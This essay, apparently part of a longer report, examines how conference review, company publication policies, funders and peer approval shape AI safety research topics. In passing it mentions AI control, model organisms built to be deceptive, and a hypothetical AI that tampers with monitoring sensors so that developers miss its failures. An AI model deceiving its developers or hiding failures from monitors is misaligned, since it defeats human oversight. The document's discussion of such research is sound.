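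Authors therefore do better with acceptance-oriented work once more than 40% of reviews are superficial (0.2/0.5), and referees do better with superficial reviewing once more than half of authors are acceptance-oriented (0.3/0.6). Exploration and careful reviewing reinforce each other when both shares are below these thresholds, as do acceptance-oriented work and superficial reviewing when both are above them.

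| Acceptance-oriented authors | Superficial reviews | α + βy | γ + κx | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.18 | Both shares fall |
| 90% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.24 | Both shares rise |
| 90% | 30% | −0.05 | 0.24 | Authors improve, referees relapse |
| 40% | 30% | −0.05 | −0.06 | Both shares fall |

The third row shows why partial reform can fail. Suppose 90% of a conference's authors are acceptance-oriented and 90% of its reviews are superficial, and a campaign cuts superficial reviews to 30% for one year. Because 30% is below the 40% threshold, authors start to switch to exploratory work. But most papers still come from acceptance-oriented authors, so referees have a strong reason to go back to superficial reviews. In the model, the share of acceptance-oriented authors, x, changes at a rate of x(1 − x)(α + βy), where y is the share of superficial reviews. If referees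 adjust as readily as authors, y changes at a rate of y(1 − y)(γ + κx). With these numbers, referees return to superficial reviews about 11 times as fast as authors switch to exploratory work, and both shares return to a high level. To succeed on its own, the campaign would have to cut superficial reviews to about 4%. It would also succeed if it changed both groups at once, as in the last row.

Permanent measures can also fail if they are too weak. If the conference paid extra referees to review half of all papers carefully, and those reviews decided the outcome, acceptance-oriented work would still have the higher payoff when all the other reviews were superficial, by −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The conference would need to cover more than 60% of papers to be sure of success. A permanent reward for careful reviewing would have to exceed 0.3. A temporary reward can work if it lasts until both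 groups have a reason to keep up their new habits.

Faster writing can make the problem worse even when every referee is careful. In Liu and colleagues' example, careful referees give exploratory authors an expected profit of 0.45 per paper and acceptance-oriented authors 0.35. If acceptance-oriented authors can write two papers in the time it takes to write one exploratory paper, their expected profit over that time is 0.70, compared with 0.45 for exploratory authors, and careful reviewing no longer deters them.

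Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and didn't fit them to any conference. The model also assumes that acceptance-oriented work is worth less to science, which is the claim that most needs proof. In their example, the bad outcome produces 40% less scientific value from the same number of accepted papers if each acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 of an exploratory one, but 20% more if each is worth 1.2. The basic model doesn't limit acceptances, as most conferences do, and it doesn't include topics. It applies to topic choice only if some topics are easier to review superficially than others, as a benchmark with a table of scores may be easier than a long field study.

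### More papers than referees can read

Conference reviewers do face the workload described in the model. ICLR received 19,525 submissions for 2026, 68% more than the year before, while its list of reviewers grew by only 18%, according to its fact sheet. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) reported 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people, or about four each. ICML's integrity chairs, Su and Su, write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of good reviewers has also grown much more slowly than submissions.

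Some referees have responded by having a language model write their reviews. Pangram, which sells software for detecting machine-written text and so has a commercial interest in the subject, classified 21% of ICLR's 2026 reviews as entirely machine-written. ICLR gives no count of its own, but it ran two detectors and told senior reviewers which reviews both had flagged, as one possible sign of poor quality. A machine-written review isn't necessarily superficial, and many people write superficial reviews without a language model.

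Authors also use AI tools. ICLR found that many papers cited works that don't exist, and rejected every paper where people had confirmed the fault. ICLR (2025) also warned of authors who may have submitted several slightly different versions of one paper. Pangram found that 9% of submissions were more than half machine-written. For its 2026 position papers, which argue for a view about the field, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 submissions (18.4%) without review for breaking its rules on AI use. It asked authors to show that people had contributed substantially to another 123.

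All this fits the model's assumption that referees are under pressure, but it doesn't show that the feedback exists. Showing that would require evidence that heavier workloads made reviews more superficial and that authors then changed what they studied.

Machine-written papers may affect the mix of topics more directly. ICLR's opinion is that current AI systems have poor taste in research questions even when their results are correct. It cites complaints from another conference's organisers about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability", meaning poor machine-written papers on theory and interpretability, but gives no count by topic. If some topics are easier to automate, they may fill up with papers without anyone having decided that they matter more. Paper counts would then be an even worse measure of the human effort a topic receives.

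### Impact statements

Conferences have tried to influence what authors think about as well as how many papers they submit. In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. Authors could write that this didn't apply if their paper was very theoretical. Reviewers had to check that the statement was adequate but couldn't reject a paper solely because of it.

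Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that the conference organisers sent 13 papers with good technical reviews to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the broader impact statement or removed problematic data.

The requirement could hardly have changed the topics of the papers it applied to, because researchers had already finished the work. Ethics boards and funders usually intervene much earlier, as Prunkl and colleagues point out. They hoped that writing the statements would eventually lead researchers to choose more beneficial projects, but feared that people would treat ethics as a formality.

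Asking researchers about harms earlier, at the funding stage, doesn't guarantee useful answers either. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British trial in which nanoscientists applying for grants had to list the possible harms of their work. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory accidents, and none mentioned future effects on society. Some later said they had felt unqualified to answer.

In 2020, NeurIPS gave authors little guidance on broader impact statements, and many were unsure how referees would assess them, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) reports that the organisers then replaced the separate section with a checklist on responsible research, which also covers reproducibility. The 2025 rules let authors discuss negative effects anywhere in the paper but counted the discussion towards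 the page limit, unlike the 2020 statement. Discussion of harm therefore competed with experiments for space.

None of these studies measured whether the statements changed what people worked on. The share of AI ethics papers in *Whose Safety?* stayed fairly steady, but the count starts in 2020, the year of the requirement, so there are no earlier years to compare with. Researchers could learn more by comparing topics at NeurIPS and a similar conference without the requirement for several years before and after 2020.

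### Position papers and limits on submissions

NeurIPS opened a track for position papers in 2025 and repeated it in 2026. The track could help topics where an argument is more useful than another experiment. Zhang's position paper, for example, might have been harder to get into a conference that accepted only new methods. But NeurIPS describes the first year as a forum on "hot topics", which suggests the track may add to the attention popular topics already receive. NeurIPS also acknowledges that the criteria are more subjective than its community is used to, which makes the judging less predictable. Neither announcement compares the topics of position papers with those of the main conference.

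ICLR's newest rules, for 2027, allow each person to be an author on at most 20 submissions. Only one of those may be a paper with no author qualified to review for the conference. The organisers wanted to protect reviewers' time, and say that 20 papers is still far more than one person could properly contribute to. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 in 2026, so that limit will affect few people.

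The one-paper limit could matter more. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and referees accepted them at about half the rate of papers by programme committee members. About 40% of the submissions without a qualified reviewer shared an author with another such submission. If nothing else had changed, the limit would have removed at most 8% of all submissions (0.4 × 20%), and fewer in practice because each author could keep one. ICLR expects the numbers to be much higher for 2027.

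Neither limit refers to topics, but the one-paper limit may affect some topics more than others. ICLR admits that it will constrain experienced interdisciplinary researchers who have published elsewhere. A sociologist with twenty journal articles about welfare offices could submit two papers on fraud-detection software only if a qualified reviewer co-authored at least one. That might lead to useful collaboration or the gift authorships that ICLR warns against. Markus and colleagues found that social scientists already write a shrinking share of research on AI's effects on society. The rules are too new for anyone to know how they have affected topics, though ICLR plans to share data on the results.

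Liu and colleagues propose a reform that addresses topic choice more directly. For suitable studies, a conference would assess the question and the planned evidence before the results are known, then promise to publish the results if the researchers carry out the plan faithfully. Some journals already do this and call it a registered report. The student could then find out whether the fraud study was publishable before spending two years on it, and wouldn't need a surprising result or an unnecessary algorithm. The referees would still have to agree that the question was worth asking, and the agency might still refuse to release its records.

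## How do funders and employers shape the research agenda?

Funders and employers can decide whether research happens at all by choosing which projects to pay for, whereas referees judge research that is already done. An employer can also stop its staff from publishing their results. Applicants adjust their proposals to what they think a funder wants, sometimes without the funder intending it.

### What AI companies have reason to study

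Much AI safety research takes place inside the companies that build the most advanced systems. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, all about preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. They assigned each paper to one of eleven approaches, then considered whether work on each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. The table summarises their reasoning.

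| Approach | Papers | Reasons for a company to pursue it | Reasons to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive | Some methods are years from use |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may help them improve models | Could bring burdensome regulation sooner |
| Robustness (coping with unusual inputs) | 10 | Allows use in riskier settings | Can reduce peak performance |
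| Safety evaluations | 9 | Regulators increasingly require them | A failed test could harm the company's reputation |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Legal liability for serious accidents | Could limit abilities that customers want |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more reliable | Some of the work is very theoretical |
| Safety by design | 2 | Governments might one day require it | Unlikely to improve current products |
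| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law | Little gain in usefulness |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little commercial benefit | Could alarm the public or create legal liability |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Systems that cooperate well are more useful | Hard to say whose system caused a failure |
| Control | 0 | Might allow use of models that developers can't fully trust | Implies that the models have bad intentions |

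Model organisms are simple systems that researchers build with a fault, such as deceptiveness, to study that fault. Safety by design means replacing today's methods with ones that are safer from the start, ideally with a mathematical proof of safety.

The four largest approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers. The largest includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, so even a company that didn't care about safety would have a commercial reason to work on it. Within this approach, Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour methods that bring quick benefits over speculative ones, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

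This analysis of incentives is informal and could fit many different results. Progress on interpretability might encourage governments to pass rules that companies dislike, or it might give the leading company an advantage once those rules exist. The first argument would have explained the opposite result, in which the three companies published nothing on interpretability. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers (the researchers give the total as both 19 and 17), so the number of papers may reflect Anthropic's history more than incentives that all three companies share.

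The counts also miss some relevant work. For example, Google DeepMind has developed a set of tests for cooperation among AI systems, but the title of its paper on them didn't contain any of the search terms. Companies may be especially reluctant to publish research on robustness, because it could help attackers.

Companies' incentives still matter to outsiders who want to have an impact, because outsiders add little by doing what a company would soon do anyway. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to keep neglecting model organisms, safety by design and, less certainly, safety among several AI systems. They expect modest growth in control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. They don't claim that the neglected approaches are the most promising, and other funders may already support them. The British government's research agency ARIA, for example, has put £59 million into a programme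 on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, a form of safety by design.

Safety evaluations are an exception to the advice to avoid research that companies already do. A company might design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass, so independent tests can be valuable even when the company runs many of its own.

Companies can also influence people they don't employ. Google DeepMind ran a competition for new unlearning methods, and more than a thousand teams entered. Those teams' work wouldn't appear in a count of company papers.

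At least one company has changed its priorities since July 2024. In late 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. This doesn't test the predictions about smaller topics, such as control. Conference counts like the one in *Whose Safety?* can't test them either, because companies publish a lot of their research elsewhere. Testing them would require repeating the original count for the years since.

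### What a company lets its staff publish

Researchers who join a company accept its rules on publishing, but David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many believe they must work in industry to study the leading models. Some employees report having little more access than academics. Higher pay also attracts researchers, since the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

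According to Transformer, DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what their staff could publish around 2022. The article's evidence on how this affects the choice of topics comes from one former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity because he feared professional retaliation. He described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was sound. The process "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", he said, because people don't want to spend months on something they may be unable to publish.

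One anonymous account can't show how common this is, and a former employee may have grievances. Transformer also quotes a former researcher, possibly the same person, who said OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and spoke under his own name, remembers being fairly free to do research with no commercial use. He suspects such research is harder to do there now.

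A company's review of its researchers' papers could plausibly influence what they study, even if the company never forbids a topic. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of papers with flattering results and 30% of papers with unflattering ones. A researcher could study whether the company's chatbot makes its users lonelier, with a 70% chance of an unflattering result, or how well it translates, with a 10% chance. The loneliness study then has a 48% chance of approval and the translation study an 84% chance, so a researcher who needs publications has a strong reason to choose translation.

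Such a review would also distort what outsiders read. If many teams ran the loneliness study, 30% would get flattering results, but 56% of the published papers would report them (0.27/0.48).

Companies have good reasons to keep some research private. Publishing it could help criminals get around a safeguard, or help a competitor or a foreign government build a more capable system. A suppressed paper can still have an impact. If it reports a flaw in the company's chatbot and the company quietly fixes the flaw, users benefit and the researcher loses only the credit.

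Commercial incentives do not decide everything either. Anthropic researchers pioneered work on model organisms, although Delaney and colleagues think it offers companies little reputational benefit and could increase their legal risk. An outside auditor could learn more about the effect of publication review by comparing the safety studies a company publishes with all those it starts.

### Does company money bring more citations?

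Companies also pay for research at universities, and the papers they fund are highly cited. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) compared 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, focusing on 2018 to 2022, and identified funders mainly from the papers' acknowledgements. They counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as "Big Tech", so the label is slightly misleading.

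| Recorded funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Other funders | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

They also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funders and 2% of those with none. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, so the comparison is unfair because the citation threshold differs between groups. A paper needed at least 570 citations to count in the company-funded group, whose h-index is 570, but at least 893 in the group with other funders, whose h-index is 893.

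Dividing by the number of papers also favours small groups. Suppose the two groups had identical citation patterns, and that doubling the required number of citations always halved the number of papers that qualified. The share of highly cited papers would still be 2.3 times as high in the company-funded group, only because it is smaller. The medians don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of a real difference.

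That difference doesn't show that company money caused the extra citations. Companies may choose to fund well-known researchers or popular topics. They also pay for software that thousands of later papers use and cite, such as PyTorch, a machine-learning tool that Meta created. The group with no recorded funding is a poor baseline, because some authors forget to acknowledge their funders and company employees may not count their salaries as funding. The researchers report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say that funding type therefore accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The usual method is to square the correlation, which gives about 1.8%.

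The evidence that company-funded research is insular is weaker still. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers at a rate about 2 percentage points above the average for all three groups (papers with company funding, other funding and no funding), but the other two groups cited papers from their own group even more disproportionately. The ten fields that company-funded papers cited most received 77% of their citations, compared with 75% from papers with other funders and 72% from papers with none, so any narrowing was small.

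A researcher who switched to a company's favourite topic might therefore get the grant but not the citations. A better test would compare people who narrowly won a company's research award with people who narrowly missed it. The study covers AI in general and doesn't separate safety or ethics, where companies' influence could differ. It also found that companies funded about 10% of the papers and other funders about 51%, though acknowledgements probably understate companies' role.

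### A few large donors

Outside the AI companies, safety research depends heavily on a few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funder is the foundation Good Ventures. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder, reports that the donor has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants or looking to donate, gives higher figures. Many are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another's projects.

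| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the four funders' total would fall from 82% to 59%, even though its own spending would more than double. Of the four, only the OpenAI Foundation is new to the field. The *AI safety funder bulletin* remarks that the other big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors.

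The $400 million for 2025 is hard to reconcile with the $205 million over nearly two years, though the two figures may cover different grants. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future donations posted on a forum, implies that the whole field received only about $217 million in 2025 under a strict definition of safety.

The best defence of this concentration is that these donors paid for the work when few others would. Krueger told Transformer that for years most academics regarded research on aligning advanced AI as very fringe. American federal agencies still have little interest in funding it. If Coefficient Giving had waited for a broad coalition of funders, many of today's safety researchers might never have entered the field. A programme that trains newcomers needs money before it has results, and one committed donor can provide it without persuading a sceptical committee.

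A dominant funder can also see most of the field's projects at once and avoid paying for the same study twice. In Kitcher's example of the 100 chemists, a planner divided people between methods better than competition did. But a dominant funder's mistakes affect everyone. If each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly dismissing a good topic, a single funder will leave it without money 30% of the time, while five funders who judge independently will all dismiss it only about 0.2% of the time.

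Having more funders also makes bad topics more likely to be funded, because only one funder has to say yes. If five funders each have an independent 10% chance of backing a useless project, there is a 41% chance that at least one will fund it. That risk may be acceptable in a young field with many untested ideas.

The larger problem is that funders rarely judge independently. In the recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff write that they are advising dozens of other AI safety funders. A new donor who follows that advice adds money but may do little to correct the adviser's mistakes. According to the post, Coefficient Giving also closed an open call for proposals so its staff could spend more time on strategy and finding people to lead projects. This may get important work started sooner, but an outsider with an unexpected idea has one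 less place to send it.

Coefficient Giving argues that the field needs more funders, partly to support areas and organisations that Good Ventures isn't well placed to fund. It says it can typically recommend opportunities to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. This estimate comes from an appeal to donors, so it should be treated with some caution. If it is roughly right, good projects are short of money for reasons unrelated to their quality.

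According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Anthropic's large share of the company papers fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that grantmakers caused the surge elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability also suits universities, because it produces publishable papers and doesn't require the largest models. Academics might therefore have taken it up without special funding.

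### When donors' money comes from AI companies

In future, much more of the philanthropic money may come from the AI companies. *AI safety philanthropic capital* describes a scenario in which Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation together provide about $6.8 billion a year for safety, a little over half of it from the founders. In that scenario, the field couldn't usefully absorb that much until 2033. The scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the result depends heavily on how much of Anthropic the founders own and what they decide to give away.

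The amounts today are much smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors supported the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026.

Donors whose wealth comes from an AI company could lose money if the research they fund led to strict regulation or showed that a product was unsafe. They might still fund excellent research, since many of them understand the technology and may care about its dangers more than most rich people do. But even if they never interfered, an applicant might avoid proposing a study that could embarrass them, just as an employee might avoid writing a paper that the communications staff would dislike.

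Funders can reduce their financial conflicts of interest. According to a listing of funders on Manifund, a grant-making platform, Coefficient Giving has arranged for equity from an investment to go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its funding of AI policy stays independent of any financial interest in the companies affected. This protects the funder's own decisions but doesn't help an applicant whose other possible funders all hold shares in the same company.

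### Writing what the funder wants to read

Applicants may choose a topic, or at least mention it, because they expect funders to like it. In the summer of 2025, Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues surveyed 457 software-engineering researchers for *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software* (2026). Of these, 58% felt under pressure to link their research to generative AI, or to collaborate with AI researchers, in order to stay relevant, progress in their field or secure funding. One respondent wrote that a project proposal "MUST mention something about GenAI; otherwise, you're irrelevant". Another felt that software engineering had become "a second-class AI community".

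The question combines so many things that we can't tell from the 58% how many people had funders in mind. Someone worried about looking out of date would give the same answer as someone who had lost a grant. It is also unclear whether the percentage covers everyone who answered or only those who use generative AI in their research. The researchers emailed invitations to authors from leading journals and conferences, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply.

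Many of these people may also think the topic deserves the attention. Among respondents who used generative AI for research, 85% expected it to substantially affect their field within five years. Pressure to study something important can be good, such as when a funder asks for research on a new disease.

When applicants tailor proposals to funders' interests, the harm depends on whether they change their research or only their wording. Suppose a researcher who studies why large software projects run late adds a paragraph on chatbots to win a grant. If the study stays the same, the main harm is a misleading proposal and a slightly wrong count of who works on what. If the researcher drops the original question to test chatbots instead, and dozens of others do the same, the field may lose useful research on why projects run late.

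Applicants have an incentive to add a paragraph about generative AI to their proposals, because it might take only an afternoon to write and could raise their chance of a grant from, say, 20% to 25%. Once everyone has added one, nobody has an advantage, but an applicant who leaves it out may still fall behind. A funder could weaken this incentive by stating that it doesn't expect every proposal to involve AI, and by publishing examples of successful proposals that didn't.

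### Grants that tolerate failure

Funders can also change the terms of a grant without choosing its topic. Most of the evidence on this comes from biomedicine. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared the standard project grants of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with awards from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which give scientists more time and allow for early failure. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) reports that they found evidence that the Howard Hughes awards encourage more risk-taking. That comparison alone doesn't show that the NIH punishes risk, because the Howard Hughes awards could encourage risk-taking even if the NIH didn't discourage it.

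Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for a penalty on risky research by checking which of 103,164 grant cycles from 1980 to 2015 the NIH renewed. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers each grant produced, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

| Measure of risk | Fall in the renewal rate |
|---|---|
| Results were extremely good or extremely poor | 9.5 percentage points |
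| Work disrupted existing knowledge | 11.1 points |
| Scientist moved away from earlier work | 6.9 points |
| Scientist stood apart from others in the field | 4.0 points |

The last two measures are the most relevant to topic choice. The renewal rate is 6.9 percentage points lower for scientists who change direction, at about 38% instead of about 45%, which is a relative decline of 15.2%. If the same odds applied at every renewal, a scientist who kept the same direction would receive an average of 0.83 further grants, and one who changed direction would receive 0.63, about a quarter fewer. A laboratory that relies on these grants to pay its staff therefore has good reason to avoid changing direction.

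These comparisons are observational, so scientists who change direction may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and some may have moved because their earlier work was failing. A few rejections were presumably correct, especially under the first measure, which treats complete failures as a sign of risk. But the data include only people who had already won a first grant. If cautious committees had turned away the riskiest proposals before then, the full penalty would be larger.

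Grants on more novel subjects had higher renewal rates, although the penalty for risk was steeper among them, so Azoulay and Greenblatt distinguish novelty from risk. Joining a new and rapidly growing topic is novel, but it may be safer for a researcher than staying with an old question that everyone else has left.

They suspect that the penalty is larger than society should want, partly because, among grants that the NIH renewed, patents cited the papers from risky grants more often than those from safer ones. This evidence is only suggestive. If risky projects face a higher bar, the ones that clear it should be unusually good, so we can learn little from their success about the projects that just missed.

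In a survey of scientists who had received money from Fast Grants, a programme designed to award funding quickly, 78% said they would change their research significantly if grant agencies' demands didn't constrain them, for example by moving to new topics or testing ideas that others consider unlikely. This figure may overstate how much scientists would change, because it is easy to say this in a survey and people who sought out an unusual funder may be more frustrated with the usual ones.

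### How much of this applies to AI?

The general lesson from biomedical research probably applies to AI, because a researcher in either field who will lose a salary after one failed project has a reason to choose a topic that is less likely to fail. The effect sizes probably don't apply, because the funding works differently. Expert panels at the NIH score thousands of proposals, whereas a small staff makes many of the decisions at an AI safety funder. That staff could take more risks than a panel, or it could more consistently favor the topics it finds fashionable. Company researchers have a salary whether or not anyone renews a grant, so publication review and their managers' priorities may matter more to them.

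Moving to a new topic is also easier in some areas of AI, such as building benchmarks, than in biomedicine, so longer grants should make less difference in those areas than in work that takes years to set up. They could matter more for the student's fraud study. A funder could remove much of the risk by promising to keep paying if the agency withdrew and to accept an honest account of what went wrong.

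The pace of AI development complicates the case for longer grants. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. A five-year grant for a narrow project could outlast the systems it was meant to study. Funders could avoid this by committing to a person or a broad problem for five years and letting the researcher change methods. But if they chose the person by citations or by reputation among their own friends, the longer grant would protect whatever topics had earned that person citations or a reputation.

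## Does approval from fellow researchers draw work away from hard problems?

Colleagues' opinions can influence a researcher's choice of topic before any funder or referee sees the work. Colleagues decide whom to invite onto a project, whose posts to share and which problems to describe to newcomers as serious. Some people in AI safety complain that this approval goes to problems where progress is easy, and others that it goes to theory that is fun to think about but hard to check. People in AI ethics make similar complaints.

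### Searching where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024), who works on alignment theory, says he thinks most AI safety researchers choose easy problems over the ones that could decide whether humanity survives advanced AI. He calls this streetlighting, after the drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. The post is about how the field got into this state. It largely takes the claim itself for granted and refers readers to other essays for the case against particular lines of research.

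His main explanation is selection. In his example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, realises that she is making no progress and moves to governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. He is visibly making progress on something, though it is very hard to measure how much he has helped humanity survive.

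This effect could be strong even if nobody behaves badly. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. Each year, funders keep only the people with visible results, which is 20% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones. After two years, 4 people remain on hard problems and 64 on easy ones, so 94% of the field works on easy problems, although nobody has changed their mind about what matters. The result would be the same if the easy problems were also the most useful ones, a possibility Wentworth explicitly allows.

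Companies may select ideas in a similar way. In another of his examples, the head of an AI company hears from two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is so difficult that nobody should be racing to build general AI. The other's view can be stretched to permit the race. The company officially adopts the second view, and its staff then hear it from everyone around them, though nobody has refuted the first.

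Selection can't explain why newcomers drift towards easier problems before any funder has judged them. Wentworth thinks they flinch from the harder ones. Carol, the third researcher in his account, realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, so its developers might never see the failure they need to fix. She wonders whether anyone could do without the sensors, doesn't know where to begin, and within seconds turns back to something easier. She may tell herself that solving a simpler version will help a little. Most often, he says, she doesn't think about it at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful. Their approval removes the discomfort that might have sent her back to the harder problem.

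To fix this, he would recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist with a doctorate, and let them form a community largely separate from the existing field. He blames the current situation mainly on recruitment through student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* says it misdescribes the technical background of participants in MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. A commenter who described the programme's admissions said only about 20% of recent participants were undergraduates.

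### The case for working in the light

Researchers who prefer experiments reply that it makes sense to choose problems on which they can get evidence. Someone who reasons for months about machines that don't exist yet has few ways to discover an early mistake, whereas a failed experiment can reveal one within a week. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has been empirical, often through crude tricks and intuition, and predicts that progress on alignment will come the same way.

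That expectation is reasonable for failures that people can observe and fix. It is less reasonable for Carol's problem, because a system that hides its failures removes the feedback that made experiments so productive in the rest of deep learning.

A second reply is that a field can advance even if much of its work is useless. Leo Gao said in a comment that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. One of the reviewers of *The Field of AI Alignment* repeats this point. One example in the discussion was that many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and hardly noticed a paper on how performance improves with a model's size, although both turned out to be very important.

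This example supports both sides. Progress didn't depend on academics approving of the right papers, but that was partly because a wealthy company continued the work without their approval. A safety researcher with an unpopular idea may not have that kind of funding.

Some experiments may also be useful even if they don't bring us closer to controlling a system much more capable than people. A demonstration in which a model deceives its developers could persuade a minister who would never read a theoretical essay. If that is the purpose, we should judge the experiment partly by whether it changes policy and whether it informs officials accurately. A researcher who wants to alarm people has a reason to choose the most dramatic example.

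Choosing an easier problem can also be the right decision. Suppose solving a hard problem is worth 100 times as much as solving an easy one, and a researcher has a 50% chance of solving the easy one in a year. The hard problem is then the better choice only if the chance of solving it in that year is above 0.5%. Nobody knows these chances well enough to say which choice is better. Theorists also disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so a stubborn researcher could spend ten years on a problem that turns out not to matter.

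The accusation of flinching has a different weakness, because Carol can't defend herself against it. Wentworth says that if you argue someone out of one rationalisation, they will promptly find another, so any reason she gives for her choice counts as further evidence that she is rationalising. One reviewer dismissed this as "armchair psychologizing". An experimenter could equally say that theorists flinch from any test that might prove them wrong, and neither accusation helps us judge whose work is useful. The selection argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on what anyone is secretly thinking.

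### Testing the explanations

The selection argument should be fairly easy to test. A funder could ask experts to rate the difficulty of the problems in its old applications, without telling them what happened next, and then check which applicants were still working on their problems three years later. If people on hard problems left no more often than the others, that would cast serious doubt on the argument.

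A funder could test whether pressure for visible results drives people to easier problems by giving a random half of its successful applicants two years' money with no required output. If they moved to harder problems more often than the other half, the pressure was probably keeping people from those problems. If they didn't, they might be avoiding hard problems because they find them daunting, or they might sincerely think the easier problems are better. Asking them in advance what result would make them abandon a project could help distinguish these explanations, since someone who is rationalising their avoidance should keep finding reasons to continue after that result arrives.

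The remaining question is whether solving easy problems helps with hard ones. To test this, one team could plant faults in a set of models, from obvious to extremely well hidden, and ask other teams to find them using methods developed on simple cases. Finding only the obvious faults would support Wentworth's view. Finding the hidden ones too would support his critics, but not conclusively, because the testers can't build a system more capable than they are.

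### Too much status for theory?

The opposite argument is that interesting topics tend to attract more researchers than their importance justifies, because people enjoy them. Within effective altruism, suggested examples include theoretical AI safety and infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes when the amount of good or harm is infinite. Abstract work can also bring more prestige than practical work. If its benefits could take decades to appear, colleagues will struggle to tell whether a researcher is thinking deeply or getting nothing done.

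On this view, academic work should by default bring less status than concrete projects, and researchers should be able to say who will use their results. Someone with time both to write a philosophy paper on the limits of value in a finite universe and to campaign for a law on laboratory accidents might enjoy the paper more but find the law more useful.

Critics of this argument replied that hardly anyone does the supposedly overvalued work. They guessed that 20 to 100 people worked full-time on theoretical AI safety and fewer than five on infinite ethics. The defence was that the field was growing in the wrong direction, with too many newcomers choosing theory. The counts in *Whose Safety?* suggest otherwise, since hardly any newcomers took up agent foundations. However, that study didn't cover forums, where theorists publish a lot.

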